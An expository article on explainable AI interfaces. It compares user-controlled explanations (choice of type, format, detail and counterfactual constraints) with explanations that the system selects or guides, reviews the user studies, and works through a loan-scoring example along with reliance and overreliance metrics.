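# User control over AI explanations and the effects of showing several at once

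## What an explanation interface shows and what a user can control

Explainable AI (XAI) covers the methods and interfaces that show people why an AI system gave a particular output. For example, a bank can tell an applicant why a credit model turned down a loan, and a radiologist can see which region of a scan weighed most in a suggested diagnosis. Before the name existed, programmers of early rule-based expert systems had tools that showed why a rule had fired. The abbreviation XAI first appeared in 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), and caught on after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, published a paper on the subject. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 107 experiments on people who read explanations, shows that such experiments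 became common only from 2018.

An explanation method computes information about a model, and an explanation interface presents it to a user. *Human-XAI Interaction* (Chromik and Butz, 2021) defines the interface as the sum of an XAI system's outputs that the user can directly interact with. Many interfaces offer only a static explanation, which the user can read but not change, extend or replace. Others let the user ask for an explanation, choose its type, simplify it or have it address a different answer.

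Researchers disagree about who should choose which explanation is shown. Some want to leave the choice to the user because people come with different questions. Others want the system to select the explanation or guide the user to it. Another proposal is to show competing explanations, which support different answers or give conflicting reasons for the same answer, so that the user has to weigh them.

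### Five explanations of one refusal

In a simple example, a lender's model refuses a loan applicant with an income of 30,000, a debt of 20,000 and two late payments. The model adds one point for every 1,000 of income, subtracts one for every 1,000 of debt and five for every late payment, and approves applicants who have at least five points. This applicant gets 30 − 20 − 10 = 0. Real credit models are harder to read. For instance, *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), a study of how people interpret explanations, uses a three-layer neural network trained on six features of a standard home-credit dataset.

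A feature attribution scores how much each input feature raised or lowered the output relative to a baseline, usually the average applicant. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 36,000, a debt of 10,000 and one late payment, which gives a score of 21. SHAP, the widely used attribution method that Xuan and colleagues chose, divides the difference between 21 and the explained applicant's score of 0 among the features. If the formula only adds terms and the method treats the features as independent, each share is the feature's weight times its difference from the average. Debt gets −10, income −6 and late payments −5.

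These numbers are easy to misread. Debt and income both have negative scores, but raising the income would help this applicant and raising the debt would hurt. The sign shows how the current value compares with the average. It doesn't show whether raising or lowering that value would help. Xuan and colleagues open their paper with the same kind of misreading, in which someone correctly identifies the features that counted most but wrongly infers that a feature with a negative score should go up.

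A counterfactual explanation gives that sort of advice by describing a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's debt had been 15,000. There is usually more than one such change. An income of 35,000 would also have brought the applicant to five points, as would one late payment instead of two. When a method shows only one counterfactual, the reader does not see that it was selected from several.

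A rule states a condition under which the model always gives the same output. For this applicant, the rule could be that the model refuses anyone with income of at most 30,000, debt above 15,000 and two or more late payments. This rule holds exactly for the points formula, but it doesn't cover an applicant who earns 31,000.

An interface might explain a refusal by showing a similar past case, such as an earlier applicant with an income of 31,000, a debt of 22,000 and two late payments who was also refused. The reader learns that the refusal is consistent with how the lender has treated others, but has to guess which shared features mattered.

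The four explanations so far are local, which in Schwalbe and Finzel's terms means each explains an individual decision. A global explanation covers the model's logic as a whole, and here it would be the points formula.

The reasoning trace comes from a different kind of system, such as a language model to which the lender hands the application. The trace is the text that the model writes as its working before it gives an answer, and it might read: "The debt is two thirds of a year's income. Two late payments suggest trouble keeping up. Refuse." It is the easiest of the five to read but the hardest to check, whereas one can at least recompute an attribution's numbers from the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually determined the output, and a fluent trace can be unfaithful. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), a paper on the design of explanations, separates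 systems that explain and then predict from systems that predict and then explain, and warns that natural-language explanations from either kind can lose faithfulness or leave out uncertainty.

### What the user can set

Control here means control over the explanation. Some interfaces also let people correct the model itself, by relabelling data or moving a threshold, but that is a separate matter because in the loan case it would change who gets credit. A designer can give users control over any combination of six aspects of the explanation.

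The simplest thing a user can control is whether and when an explanation appears. An on-demand explanation appears only when the user asks for it. A loan officer reviewing a model's output might see "refuse" with a "why?" button beside it, and press the button before making up their own mind, afterwards or never. A user can also ask for only part of an explanation. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) built explanations for a bird-identification model that show a label or location for a body part only when the user hovers over the relevant spot.

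Control over type lets a user choose which kind of explanation to see, such as an attribution or a counterfactual. A menu or a dashboard offers this choice directly. The choice matters because users have different questions. A similar past case may be very useful to an auditor looking for unequal treatment, but it does little for an applicant who wants to know what to do next.

An explanation's format is the way its content is presented to the user. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, distinguishes text, graphics, video and voice. Changing the format should in principle leave the content unchanged, but it usually loses some information. For example, a bar chart of −10 for debt, −6 for income and −5 for late payments shows that income and late payments counted about equally, which the sentence "your debt counted most against you" leaves out.

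The user may also set the level of detail. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), a study of chat interfaces, a slider makes a language model's answer simpler or more complex. Panigrahi and colleagues instead used sliders to show or hide parts of the explanation according to their importance. With such a slider, the loan officer could cut the chart down to the single bar for debt.

Most interfaces hide the settings that generate the explanation. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations, lets users add and withdraw constraints, restrict the answer to features of interest, and change the distance function, the formula that measures the size of a change. In the loan example, the applicant can add the constraint that the late payments stay at two, since nobody can undo them, which removes one of the three counterfactuals. Whether 5,000 less debt or 5,000 more income counts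 as the smaller change then depends on the distance function. The two are equal in money, but the income change is smaller as a share of the present value (17% against 25%). For many people, though, the income change would be much harder to make.

The last thing that can vary is which answer the explanation supports, and users can make two different requests about it. The first is to ask why the model did not give another answer. Weld and Bansal, in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), imagine a user who asks an image classifier why it did not predict some other class. For a refused loan, the equivalent question is "why didn't you approve?", and the reply still explains the refusal, but by comparing it with approval. The second request is for the case in favour of approving, such as that the applicant earns more in a year than the whole debt and that two late payments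 may reflect one bad month. This explanation supports an answer the model did not give. An interface that shows it beside the reasons for refusing is showing competing explanations, whether the user asked for it or the designer included it.

### Selective, mutable and dialogic explanations

The six kinds of control describe what the user can set. Interactive explanations are also commonly sorted by the role the interaction plays in the user's thinking. In *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 studies in which people used interactive explanations and grouped the techniques by this role as selective, mutable or dialogic.

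The importance slider is an example of a selective technique. It lets the user choose how much of the explanation to show without changing the explanation itself. When the loan officer hides income and late payments, the score for debt is still −10.

With a mutable explanation, the user changes something and the explanation changes in response. Panigrahi and colleagues gave participants six drop-down menus, each altering one part of the bird in a photograph, and the model's prediction and explanation updated with the edited image. In the loan example, the officer would type 15,000 into the debt field, the output would switch to "approve", and the attribution for debt would shrink from −10 to −5. Even with only two options per menu, a user of the bird interface could explore 64 possible images.

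A dialogic explanation takes the form of an exchange. In the first conversational explainer that Xuan and colleagues built, for example, the user types a question in ordinary language. A language model works out what sort of information the question calls for and picks a method from a fixed set. The program then runs that method on the credit model and returns the result in the conversation. "Which of my details counted most?" leads to an attribution, and "what would have got me approved?" to a counterfactual. Because the method produces the numbers, the language model has less room to make them up. The user in effect controls the type of explanation without needing to know the names of the types.

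A single product can belong to more than one class. A chat window that accepts "now try it with a debt of 15,000" is dialogic in form and also mutable, because the user's request changes the explanation.

### What the experiments measure

Experiments on explanations collect questionnaire answers and records of what people did. Several of the terms sound alike, so they need careful definitions.

Perceived understanding is how well a person says they understand the system. It is typically the average of a few ratings from 1 to 7 on statements such as "I understand how the system reaches its decisions". Perceived control is how far a person feels they steer the interaction, and researchers measure it in the same way. Trust is a person's reported attitude towards the system. Most studies that measure mental effort also rely on ratings, though Reinhard and colleagues note that some use eye-tracking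 or memory performance.

Objective understanding is how well a person answers test questions about what the system does, usually measured as the percentage of correct answers. Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), cites the philosopher Michael Scriven's argument that recalling facts one was told is too weak a test, and that the person should be able to answer new questions by inference from what they learnt. For example, a question that describes a new applicant and asks what the model would decide is better than one that asks for a debt figure the person has just read. Reinhard and colleagues also distinguish understanding an explanation from understanding the AI system. If an explanation is unfaithful to the system, a reader may understand it perfectly and still predict the model badly.

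Reliance is how often a person follows the system's advice, whatever they say about it in a questionnaire. A loan officer may report low trust in the model and still follow its advice at the end of a long day. Overreliance is following the advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Researchers can measure these only on cases with a known right answer, such as past loans where the records show who repaid. The table gives one loan officer's decisions on ten such cases.

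| Application | Model's advice | Officer's decision | Right decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | approve | approve | right advice, followed |
| 2 | approve | approve | approve | right advice, followed |
| 3 | refuse | refuse | refuse | right advice, followed |
| 4 | approve | approve | approve | right advice, followed |
| 5 | refuse | refuse | refuse | right advice, followed |
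| 6 | refuse | approve | refuse | right advice, rejected |
| 7 | approve | approve | refuse | wrong advice, followed |
| 8 | refuse | refuse | approve | wrong advice, followed |
| 9 | approve | approve | refuse | wrong advice, followed |
| 10 | refuse | approve | approve | wrong advice, rejected |

The model was right six times and wrong four times. The four measures divide up the same ten rows differently.

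| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | officer's right decisions ÷ all decisions | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Reliance | decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| Overreliance | wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |
| Underreliance | right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 1 ÷ 6 = 17% |

Suppose a new interface makes the officer more sceptical, and they now also reject the advice on applications 5 and 7. Overreliance falls to 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, and underreliance rises to 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. Accuracy stays at 60% because the officer gains one right decision and loses another. A paper that reported only the drop in overreliance would give the impression that the officer's decisions had improved.

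Studies use different denominators, so their percentages are not always comparable. Some divide the number of times people followed wrong advice by all decisions, which here gives 30% instead of the 75% in the table. Reinhard and colleagues' review also includes error detection, the share of wrong advice that people rejected (here 1 in 4), which is the complement of overreliance.

A match is also weak evidence of the model's influence, because the officer might have approved application 1 without any advice. Some experiments therefore ask for a decision both before and after showing the advice. When the answer is a number, researchers can then compute the weight of advice, which is the change in the person's answer divided by the difference between their first answer and the advice. An officer who first estimates the risk of default at 40%, sees the model's estimate of 60% and settles on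 50% has a weight of advice of 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5.

### Why a rating and a test score can move in opposite directions

Perceived and objective understanding are different things, and a person can score high on one and low on the other. Suppose two loan officers have just seen explanations of the same refusal. The first read one sentence, which said that a debt of 15,000 would have led to approval. This officer found it clear and rates their understanding 6 out of 7. The second saw the full points formula, found it difficult and rates their understanding 3. Both then predict the model's decision on an applicant with an income of 36,000, a debt of 25,000 and no late payments. The first officer has concluded that the lender refuses anyone with a debt above 15,000, and answers "refuse". The second calculates 36 − 25 = 11 points and correctly answers "approve".

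The first officer rated how the sentence felt to read. People think they understand how things work in more detail than they do, and tend to find out only when they have to use the knowledge. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. A simple local explanation strengthens the illusion because it seems complete, even though it omits that the 15,000 limit holds only for someone with this income and this payment record. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky because they hide complexity, some of which readers need to interpret them correctly. A reader who fills the gap with a guess may not realize it, and so may see no reason to rate their understanding lower.

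Giving users control over explanations can widen the gap between how well they think they understand a model and how well they can predict its answers. An officer who opens three panels and moves a slider may well rate their understanding higher because they put in work and saw the screen respond, even if none of the panels was relevant to the test question. Showing competing explanations can narrow the gap. An officer with a simple but false view of the model may feel less sure and predict better after reading a good case for the other answer.

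## The case for letting users choose their explanations

An applicant, a loan officer and an auditor may want an explanation of the same loan refusal for different reasons. Supporters of user control conclude that the person asking should choose the explanation.

In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Sokol and Flach (2020) object that most methods produce a single explanation, optimised by some fixed measure, and that none is "a panacea". For example, they say a disease should be explained differently to a medical student and to a patient. A system could in principle work out what each person needs, but only with a model of what that person knows and wants, which is hard to build. Sokol and Flach would rather let users, who already know these things, adjust the explanations themselves.

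Weld and Bansal, in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, also think that the best explanation depends on the audience. Unlike Sokol and Flach, they want the system to model the user's background. But they don't think a good model of the user is enough, because people tend to have follow-up questions after reading one explanation.

### Explanation as a conversation

Both papers draw on Miller's review of how people explain things to each other. Human explanations are usually dialogues, and they are usually contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. A good answer depends on the alternative the asker has in mind, which often goes unstated. Weld and Bansal imagine a classifier that labels a photo "indigo bunting", a blue bird. "Because it is blue" is a good answer for someone who expected a chickadee, but someone who wonders why the label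 wasn't "denim trousers" needs to hear about the wings and the beak. An applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" may likewise mean "rather than approve me" or "when you approved my brother". A system that doesn't allow follow-up questions has to guess which alternative the user means.

Conversation also eases a conflict between simplicity and faithfulness. A full account of a neural network's computation is too long to follow, and a reader of a shorter account can't tell whether the missing parts mattered. Weld and Bansal propose letting users "drill down until they are satisfied". In their example, a program correctly says that a photo shows a fish, but an attribution suggests that it relied on the background. The user asks for the training images that most influenced the answer. Several contain sea anemones, like the background of the photo, but they also show the same kind of fish.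 So the user erases the background, submits the photo again and checks the new explanation. Each question depends on the previous answer, so no designer could have put the whole sequence on one screen. However, people tend to overestimate how well they understand explanations, an effect called the illusion of explanatory depth, so users may feel satisfied too early.

Sokol and Flach built Glass-Box, a conversational explainer for loans that people could question by voice or text. It accepts four kinds of question. "Why?" returns the counterfactual that changes the fewest features. "Why despite?" returns one that leaves out a feature the user names, and "why given?" returns one that includes it. "What if?" lets the user propose a change and see the outcome. The refused applicant might ask "why?" and learn that a debt of 15,000 would have led to approval. If the applicant then asked "why, despite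 my debt?", the answer would be the income of 35,000 or the single late payment.

Six AI experts at a conference and eleven visitors to a research festival tried Glass-Box and gave informal feedback. Many said that the personalised explanations gave them the information they wanted, which the default one had not. Some complained that they couldn't argue with the system or convince it that its decision was wrong. Sokol and Flach had approached only people who showed an interest in the device, so the feedback is probably more favourable than it would have been from a broader group.

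The best evidence that professionals want such conversations comes from interviews. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers for half an hour each. All 26 already used attribution methods in their work and liked getting at least some understanding of complex models. But 25 disliked being unable to have a conversation with the explanation, 24 disliked being unable to follow up on it, and 23 disliked being unable to ask their own questions. Also, 24 complained that they couldn't tell how accurate an explanation was. One interviewee found it "extremely frustrating" to get one explanation per prediction and no follow-up.

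These counts show strong demand, though they come from people describing a tool they had not used. But 17 of the 26 people interviewed wanted to choose the question and let the system decide which explanation method to run, so a menu of method names would not have pleased them much.

*Dynamic Prompt Middleware* (Drosos, Williams and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 38 employees of a large software company about AI-written explanations of things like spreadsheet formulas, rather than explanations of an AI's own decisions. The typical respondent agreed that control over the response was important. In a follow-up study, 16 people preferred options that the system generated for each request to a fixed set of options, but they had trouble working out how each generated option would affect the answer.

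### Testing one's own ideas

A second argument concerns learning. Someone who reads an explanation learns what the designer thought important, whereas someone who can change the input can test their own guesses. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) contrasts one-way disclosure with "an active process of inquiry". Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, add that some people like to learn by following a process, while others, whom they call tinkerers, come to understand a technology by trying things out. Tinkerers need controls that accept an input and show the result.

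The loan officer who wrongly inferred from one counterfactual that the lender refuses anyone with a debt above 15,000 cannot discover the mistake from a static sentence. With a "what if?" box, they could enter an income of 40,000 and leave the debt at 20,000 and the late payments at two. The score would be 40 − 20 − 10 = 10 points and the model would approve, which would disprove the supposed rule. Sokol and Flach noticed the same tendency to stretch an explanation of one case to similar cases, and they point out that Glass-Box users can check such a guess with "what if?" questions.

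The benefit depends on which guesses people test. An officer who changes only the debt would see a refusal at 16,000 and an approval at 14,000, and would become surer of the false rule. Still, free exploration sometimes reveals patterns nobody was looking for. In *GAM Coach*, Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2023) recorded how 41 crowdworkers used a loan tool with adjustable inputs. They report that everyday users can discover counterintuitive patterns in a model this way, and often find them puzzling.

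### Autonomy and the cost of a change

The argument from autonomy applies most directly to counterfactuals, because a counterfactual can serve as advice about someone's life. Wang and colleagues give the example of a tool that recommends that a refused loan applicant borrow 9,000 dollars less and move from renting to having a mortgage. Most applicants can't make the second change. Which changes are realistic varies between people, and for the same person over time, so a developer can't decide in advance. GAM Coach therefore lets users specify how hard each feature is to change, within what range it may move and how many features may change at once. It then searches for the easiest changes that would lead to approval under those settings.

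The search needs a measure of how hard a set of changes is to make. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted distance. It divides the size of each feature's change by that feature's range, so that money and late payments become comparable. It then multiplies each result by a weight for how hard that change is and adds up the results for all features.

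Suppose the refused applicant tries a second lender, which gives only 0.8 points per 1,000 of income and also refuses, because the applicant is eight points short. Either 10,000 more income or 8,000 less debt would close the gap. If incomes span a range of 100,000 and debts a range of 50,000, the costs are as follows.

| Change | Change ÷ range | Cost with both weights at 1 | Cost with the income weight at 2 |
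|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by 10,000 | 10,000 ÷ 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Debt down by 8,000 | 8,000 ÷ 50,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

With equal weights, the system suggests raising the income. If an applicant doubles the weight on income because a pay rise is unlikely, the system suggests paying off debt instead, as it does for any income weight above 1.6. If the applicant keeps the weights equal but caps the rise in income at 5,000, the smallest weighted change is 5,000 more income and 4,000 less debt (0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13). If the applicant also allows only one feature to change, the system suggests 8,000 less debt. The lender's model stays the same throughout and each suggestion would have led to approval, so the settings determine which of these true statements the applicant sees.

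Default weights would be enough if people mostly agreed on what is hard to change. Choudhury and colleagues tested this with 20 crowdworkers, who chose between two ways of getting a refused loan approved. In every pair, one option had the smaller unweighted distance, and the other had the smaller distance under weights the researchers had set by their own judgement of difficulty. Participants chose the second option only 36% of the time, so unweighted distance matched their choices better than the researchers' weights did. Participants also disagreed widely with each other. When they ranked five features by which they would prefer to change, one put credit score second and another put it last.

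After a larger study with 41 people, the same team proposed a model of how an individual chooses. It combines personal weights with a limit on how much change the person would accept in each feature, and it predicted the preferred option 84% of the time. This is good evidence that the weights should be personal, but weaker evidence that users should set them by hand, because the researchers inferred each person's weights from choices between pairs of options, and a system could do the same. People may also prefer a counterfactual that teaches them little, and a separate experiment has tested whether setting a counterfactual's parameters helps people understand the AI model it explains.

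### Choosing a view, and adding constraints

Two recent systems differ in how much control they give users. IXAII, a prototype by Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch (2025), lets users choose among ready-made views and methods. They start by picking one of five perspectives (developer, user, business, regulator or affected person), and the interface recommends a view for that group. One tab describes the data, giving the model's inputs and their ranges, the possible outcomes and a typical input for each outcome.

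Other tabs answer different questions, such as why the model gave this output, why it did not give another one, and what would happen if the inputs changed. The answers come from four methods. SHAP and LIME both give attributions, and LIME does so by fitting a simple model to the original model's behaviour around the case. Anchors produces if-then rules, and DiCE produces a varied set of counterfactuals. A built-in guide helps newcomers match a method to their question. Users can also switch the format between text, formal expressions, tables and charts.

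Speckmann and colleagues interviewed seven people who had used the prototype, three experts and four lay users, for one to two hours each. The prototype's model classified iris flowers from four measurements. Participants' impressions were very positive, and one lay user with no prior knowledge answered most of the exercise questions unaided. One expert thought lay users would need more context, and two wanted more ways for developers to explore the data. Nobody used a version without the choices, so the interviews can't show what the choices contributed.

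Sokol and Flach would probably ask for more than a choice of explanations. They criticize tools that let users switch between techniques and displays but not alter the content of any explanation, so that "the system is interactive but the explanation is not". They also warn that a tool that combines several independent methods may give contradictory reasons for the same output.

*ReasonX* lets users change more of an explanation's content. It works on a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no conditions. The tree may be the lender's own model or a simpler one that imitates it. The user adds conditions in the same mathematical form, and a solver finds the inputs that satisfy all of them. The answer can therefore be a range of cases, whereas most counterfactual methods return single examples.

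The first lender's points formula amounts to a tree with one condition, so a session about the refused applicant could go like this:

1. The user enters the applicant's details and asks which applicants the model would approve. The answer is everyone with at least five points.
2. The user adds the constraint that the late payments stay at two. Income must now exceed debt by at least 15,000.
3. The applicant can pay off 2,000 at most, so the user adds that the debt can't go below 18,000. The income must then be at least 33,000.
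4. The user adds that the income can't go above 32,000. The tool replies that there is no answer.
5. The user withdraws the limit on debt. An income of 32,000 would now be enough if the debt were 17,000 or less.
6. The user asks for the closest approved case. With the same ranges as before and equal weights, that is an income of 32,000 and a debt of 17,000.

The fourth step produces no advice, but the applicant learns from it that no change within the stated limits would have been enough. An ordinary counterfactual method without these limits would have recommended something the applicant couldn't do. Withdrawing a constraint is as important as adding one, because constraints accumulate until the user removes them.

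ReasonX offers only two measures of distance for finding the closest case, the sum of the changes and the largest single change, though more are planned. Its users type commands in Python, so in practice they are developers, and a plain-language layer is also planned. The paper's examples show what the tool can compute, but a user study remains future work. Other developers have extended this kind of control to language models, with tools that let people edit a reasoning trace.

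Giving users more control over explanations also exposes more of the model. Each Glass-Box counterfactual reveals an exact threshold in the underlying decision tree, and Sokol and Flach note that someone who asks enough questions could reconstruct the whole tree, then copy it or game it. They suggest limiting the number of questions for users the operator doesn't trust, or replacing exact numbers with phrases such as "slightly older". Either measure reduces the control that the system was meant to provide.

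### What the view predicts

The view predicts that people who can choose, question and alter explanations will understand the model better than people who read a static explanation, and so answer more test questions about it correctly. The two main arguments differ on when this should happen. If control helps by matching explanations to people's different questions, it should help most when participants have different goals, and little when an experimenter gives everyone the same task and a static explanation that suits it. If control helps because people learn by testing their own ideas, it should help in both cases.

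Letting users choose their explanations should increase their perceived control, at least at first. Adenuga and Dodge expect the benefit of extra controls to level off or reverse once the number of controls overwhelms the user. They also describe an experiment on social media in which people felt more satisfied when controls were present, whether or not the controls worked. In their view, people's own ratings are only a stand-in for the agency they actually have.

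Supporters make two different claims about trust. According to Speckmann and colleagues, interactivity gives users a sense of agency, which promotes trust, perceived understanding and objective understanding. Lakkaraju and colleagues want trust to rise only if the interaction reveals that the model is right for the right reasons, and to fall otherwise. The two claims lead to different predictions only when the model is bad. Under the first, control should still raise trust, while under the second, both trust and overreliance should fall.

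The user tests of these systems do not show whether the predictions about understanding are correct. The tests of Glass-Box and IXAII had no comparison group, and ReasonX has not been tested with users. The evidence on GAM Coach consists of interaction logs and participants' ratings, which show that people preferred personalised plans to generic ones.

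## The case for the system selecting or guiding explanations

Supporters of system-selected explanations accept that a loan applicant, a loan officer and an auditor need different things, but doubt that each of them can tell which explanation would help. So they want the system to choose what to show, or to step in when a reader draws the wrong conclusion.

One reason for the system to select or guide explanations is that choosing among them takes effort. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that when people explain things to each other, they rarely list every cause and instead pick the ones that serve the listener. Most AI explanation methods leave this sorting to the reader, who can avoid it by simply following the AI's advice. Menus and sliders give the reader even more to do.

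Newcomers also have trouble noticing what an explanation leaves out. Before building the Explanation Navigator, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. They showed each person three explanations of one credit decision, one at a time. For each explanation, they asked which features counted most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if its value rose, and what the applicant could do to get a better score. None of the three contained the answers to all four questions, but participants rarely noticed when an answer was missing. They assumed something about how the explanation worked and inferred an answer from that assumption.

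They also made similar mistakes, and a system can prepare for mistakes that many readers share. Four of the nine thought that attribution scores showed which way to change a feature. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones. The third explanation was an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which plots the output for one applicant as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. All nine judged a feature's importance from the slope or shape of its curve. The refused loan applicant's curves would fall by five points per late payment but only one point per 1,000 of debt. Yet debt has the larger attribution, −10 against −5, because this applicant's debt is so far above average.

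### Leaving out what the reader would not use

Lai and colleagues' design greys out the features in an attribution that a reader is unlikely to find relevant. People first mark the features that matter to them in a few cases, and a small second model learns from these marks to predict which features a reader would find relevant in a new case. The same method could instead highlight surprising features for an engineer looking for errors, or features that a refused applicant could change.

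The researchers tested the filter on film reviews, which participants classified as positive or negative with an AI's help. They trained the AI on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it reached 85% accuracy. The explanation highlighted the ten words that most influenced each prediction, using one colour for positive and another for negative. Some of these words, such as "this" and "to", were uninformative.

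In the first experiment, 118 crowdworkers saw either the full highlights or highlights filtered by their own input. Some gave input by listing words that mattered to them, and others by agreeing or disagreeing with the AI's highlights. Everyone then judged the same 20 reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them. Filtering had no significant effect on accuracy or overreliance. People who had given input found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, but also found the task more mentally demanding.

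Most of the errors fell on two of the 20 reviews, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 161 people and gave some of them randomly drawn reviews. The filter used the majority opinion of people from the first experiment instead of each participant's own input. On the random reviews, it raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and cut overreliance from 44.4% to 31.5%. The AI was again right half the time, so these figures imply that underreliance also fell slightly, from about 6% to 5%, and that the filter did not just make people more sceptical. There was still no gain on the original 20 reviews, and each group had only about 40 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

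In the second experiment, the filter no longer added to people's workload or made the AI seem more useful. Lai and colleagues conclude that perceived usefulness had risen earlier because people could give input and control the output. If so, control improved people's opinion of the AI, but their decisions improved only in the experiment where others had chosen for them.

### Answering the mistake people are likely to make

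A system could predict which answer users expected instead of waiting for them to ask why the AI didn't give it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They call the usual kind of explanation unilateral because it lists everything in favour of the AI's choice without mentioning any alternative.

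A loan officer might look only at income and debt, find a margin of 10 points and expect an approval. A unilateral explanation of the refusal would cover all three features. A contrastive explanation would contain only the fact that many people would approve and the 10 points that the model subtracts for two late payments.

Participants in the experiment had to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. The system scored each exercise by how well it matched the person's fitness, goals and preferences, weighting each match. It had two sets of weights, one based on an exercise scientist's choices and one based on ordinary people's choices. The second set predicted what a typical participant would pick.

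One fictional person, Natalie, wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates, and the predicted human choice is resistance training. The system compares the two by subtracting the weighted scores of one exercise from those of the other. Suppose the expert weights are 3 for flexibility and 2 for muscle. If pilates matches these goals by 1 and 0.5, and resistance training by 0 and 1, the differences are 3 − 0 = +3 for flexibility and 1 − 2 = −1 for muscle. Both exercises suit Natalie's wish to train indoors, so the system leaves that out. A language model then writes a short text explaining why pilates is better for flexibility, while acknowledging that resistance training builds more muscle.

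The researchers recruited 800 people and kept 628 after removing those who had answered too fast, too slowly or apparently at random. Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 tasks under one of five conditions, then another five alone. The table shows the share of correct answers in the last five tasks, adjusted for how well people did in the first five.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct answers afterwards, without help |
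|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, given first | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted answer learned significantly more than those who saw unilateral explanations, and were no less accurate during the 14 tasks. The learning gap was eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five, and the researchers measured it only minutes later. The difference between using a predicted and a random alternative was only marginally significant, so some of the benefit may come from seeing any comparison. The comparison with no AI is less reliable because the researchers removed people who performed near chance from the groups that had AI help, but not from the group without it.

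Participants whose answer the system had predicted reported more autonomy and felt more competent than those who had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, even though being asked would seem to give people more say. The researchers had expected this because a system that comments on every decision can feel like a micromanager. Predicting each individual's answer might work better than predicting the average person's. Other researchers have developed an adaptive method that balances what a user prefers against how well they perform.

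### Blocking a misreading

The misreadings in the interviews suggest that the system could also pair an explanation with one that corrects the conclusion people tend to draw from it. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, call these complementary explanations. An applicant who sees only the attribution may think that the debt has to come down, because it has the largest score. A counterfactual would show that 5,000 more income would also be enough. Someone who sees only the counterfactual with one late payment may think that late payments counted most, but the attribution would show that they counted least.

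To build a pair, the designer lists what the first explanation states and what it leaves open, then looks for a second one that covers what readers would otherwise be likely to guess. The second explanation should add something new, possibly at a different level of detail, without repeating too much, but it should share enough with the first for readers to connect them. The framework defines information gain as the content of the second explanation minus its overlap with the first. Suppose the first explanation is a counterfactual. An attribution with five units of content that shares two with the counterfactual has a gain of three. A rule with five units that shares four has a gain of one. A global ranking of features with five units and no overlap has a gain of five, but it would be a poor second explanation because readers could not relate it to their own case.

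The framework has no fixed formula for counting these units, and the paper includes no user study. Later interviews by Xuan and colleagues give some reason for doubt. In their second stage, the nine participants saw the attribution, the counterfactual and the ICE curve side by side, so the answers to all the questions were on the screen. Many used the explanation they found most intuitive for every question. One wrongly used the curve to judge a feature's importance, found that the attribution agreed, and took this as proof that the method was sound. In the third stage, participants could question the team's first conversational explainer, but their earlier misreadings often persisted despite its well-chosen answers.

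Xuan and colleagues concluded that people also need to hear why their inference doesn't follow. Research on misconceptions in learning supports this. It finds that people revise a false belief more readily when they learn both why it is wrong and what is right. The Explanation Navigator puts this into practice in a conversation about one explanation:

1. A language model works out what the user's question is trying to find out.
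2. It compares this with a written description of the current explanation, which covers its purpose, how the method works and what nobody can infer from it.
3. If the explanation can't answer the question, the system says so and gives the reason.
4. The system then runs a method that can answer the question and presents the result.

If an officer looks at the attribution and asks whether the applicant should lower the debt, the system would first warn that these scores can't show the effect of a change, and then show a counterfactual.

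In an online experiment with 316 people, each participant saw either attributions or ICE curves for two sample applicants. One group had only the explanation, another also had a version of the chatbot that stopped after the third step, and a third had the explanation and the full Navigator. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each applicant. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of these questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

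| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits explained | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, questions it can't answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curve, questions it can't answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Attribution, questions it can answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Participants did better with the full Navigator than with the shorter version on the questions the explanation could not answer, even though they only had to recognise that there was no answer. They also did better on the questions that did have an answer. This suggests that the chatbot had not simply taught them to reply "cannot tell" more often, which should have lowered their scores on those questions.

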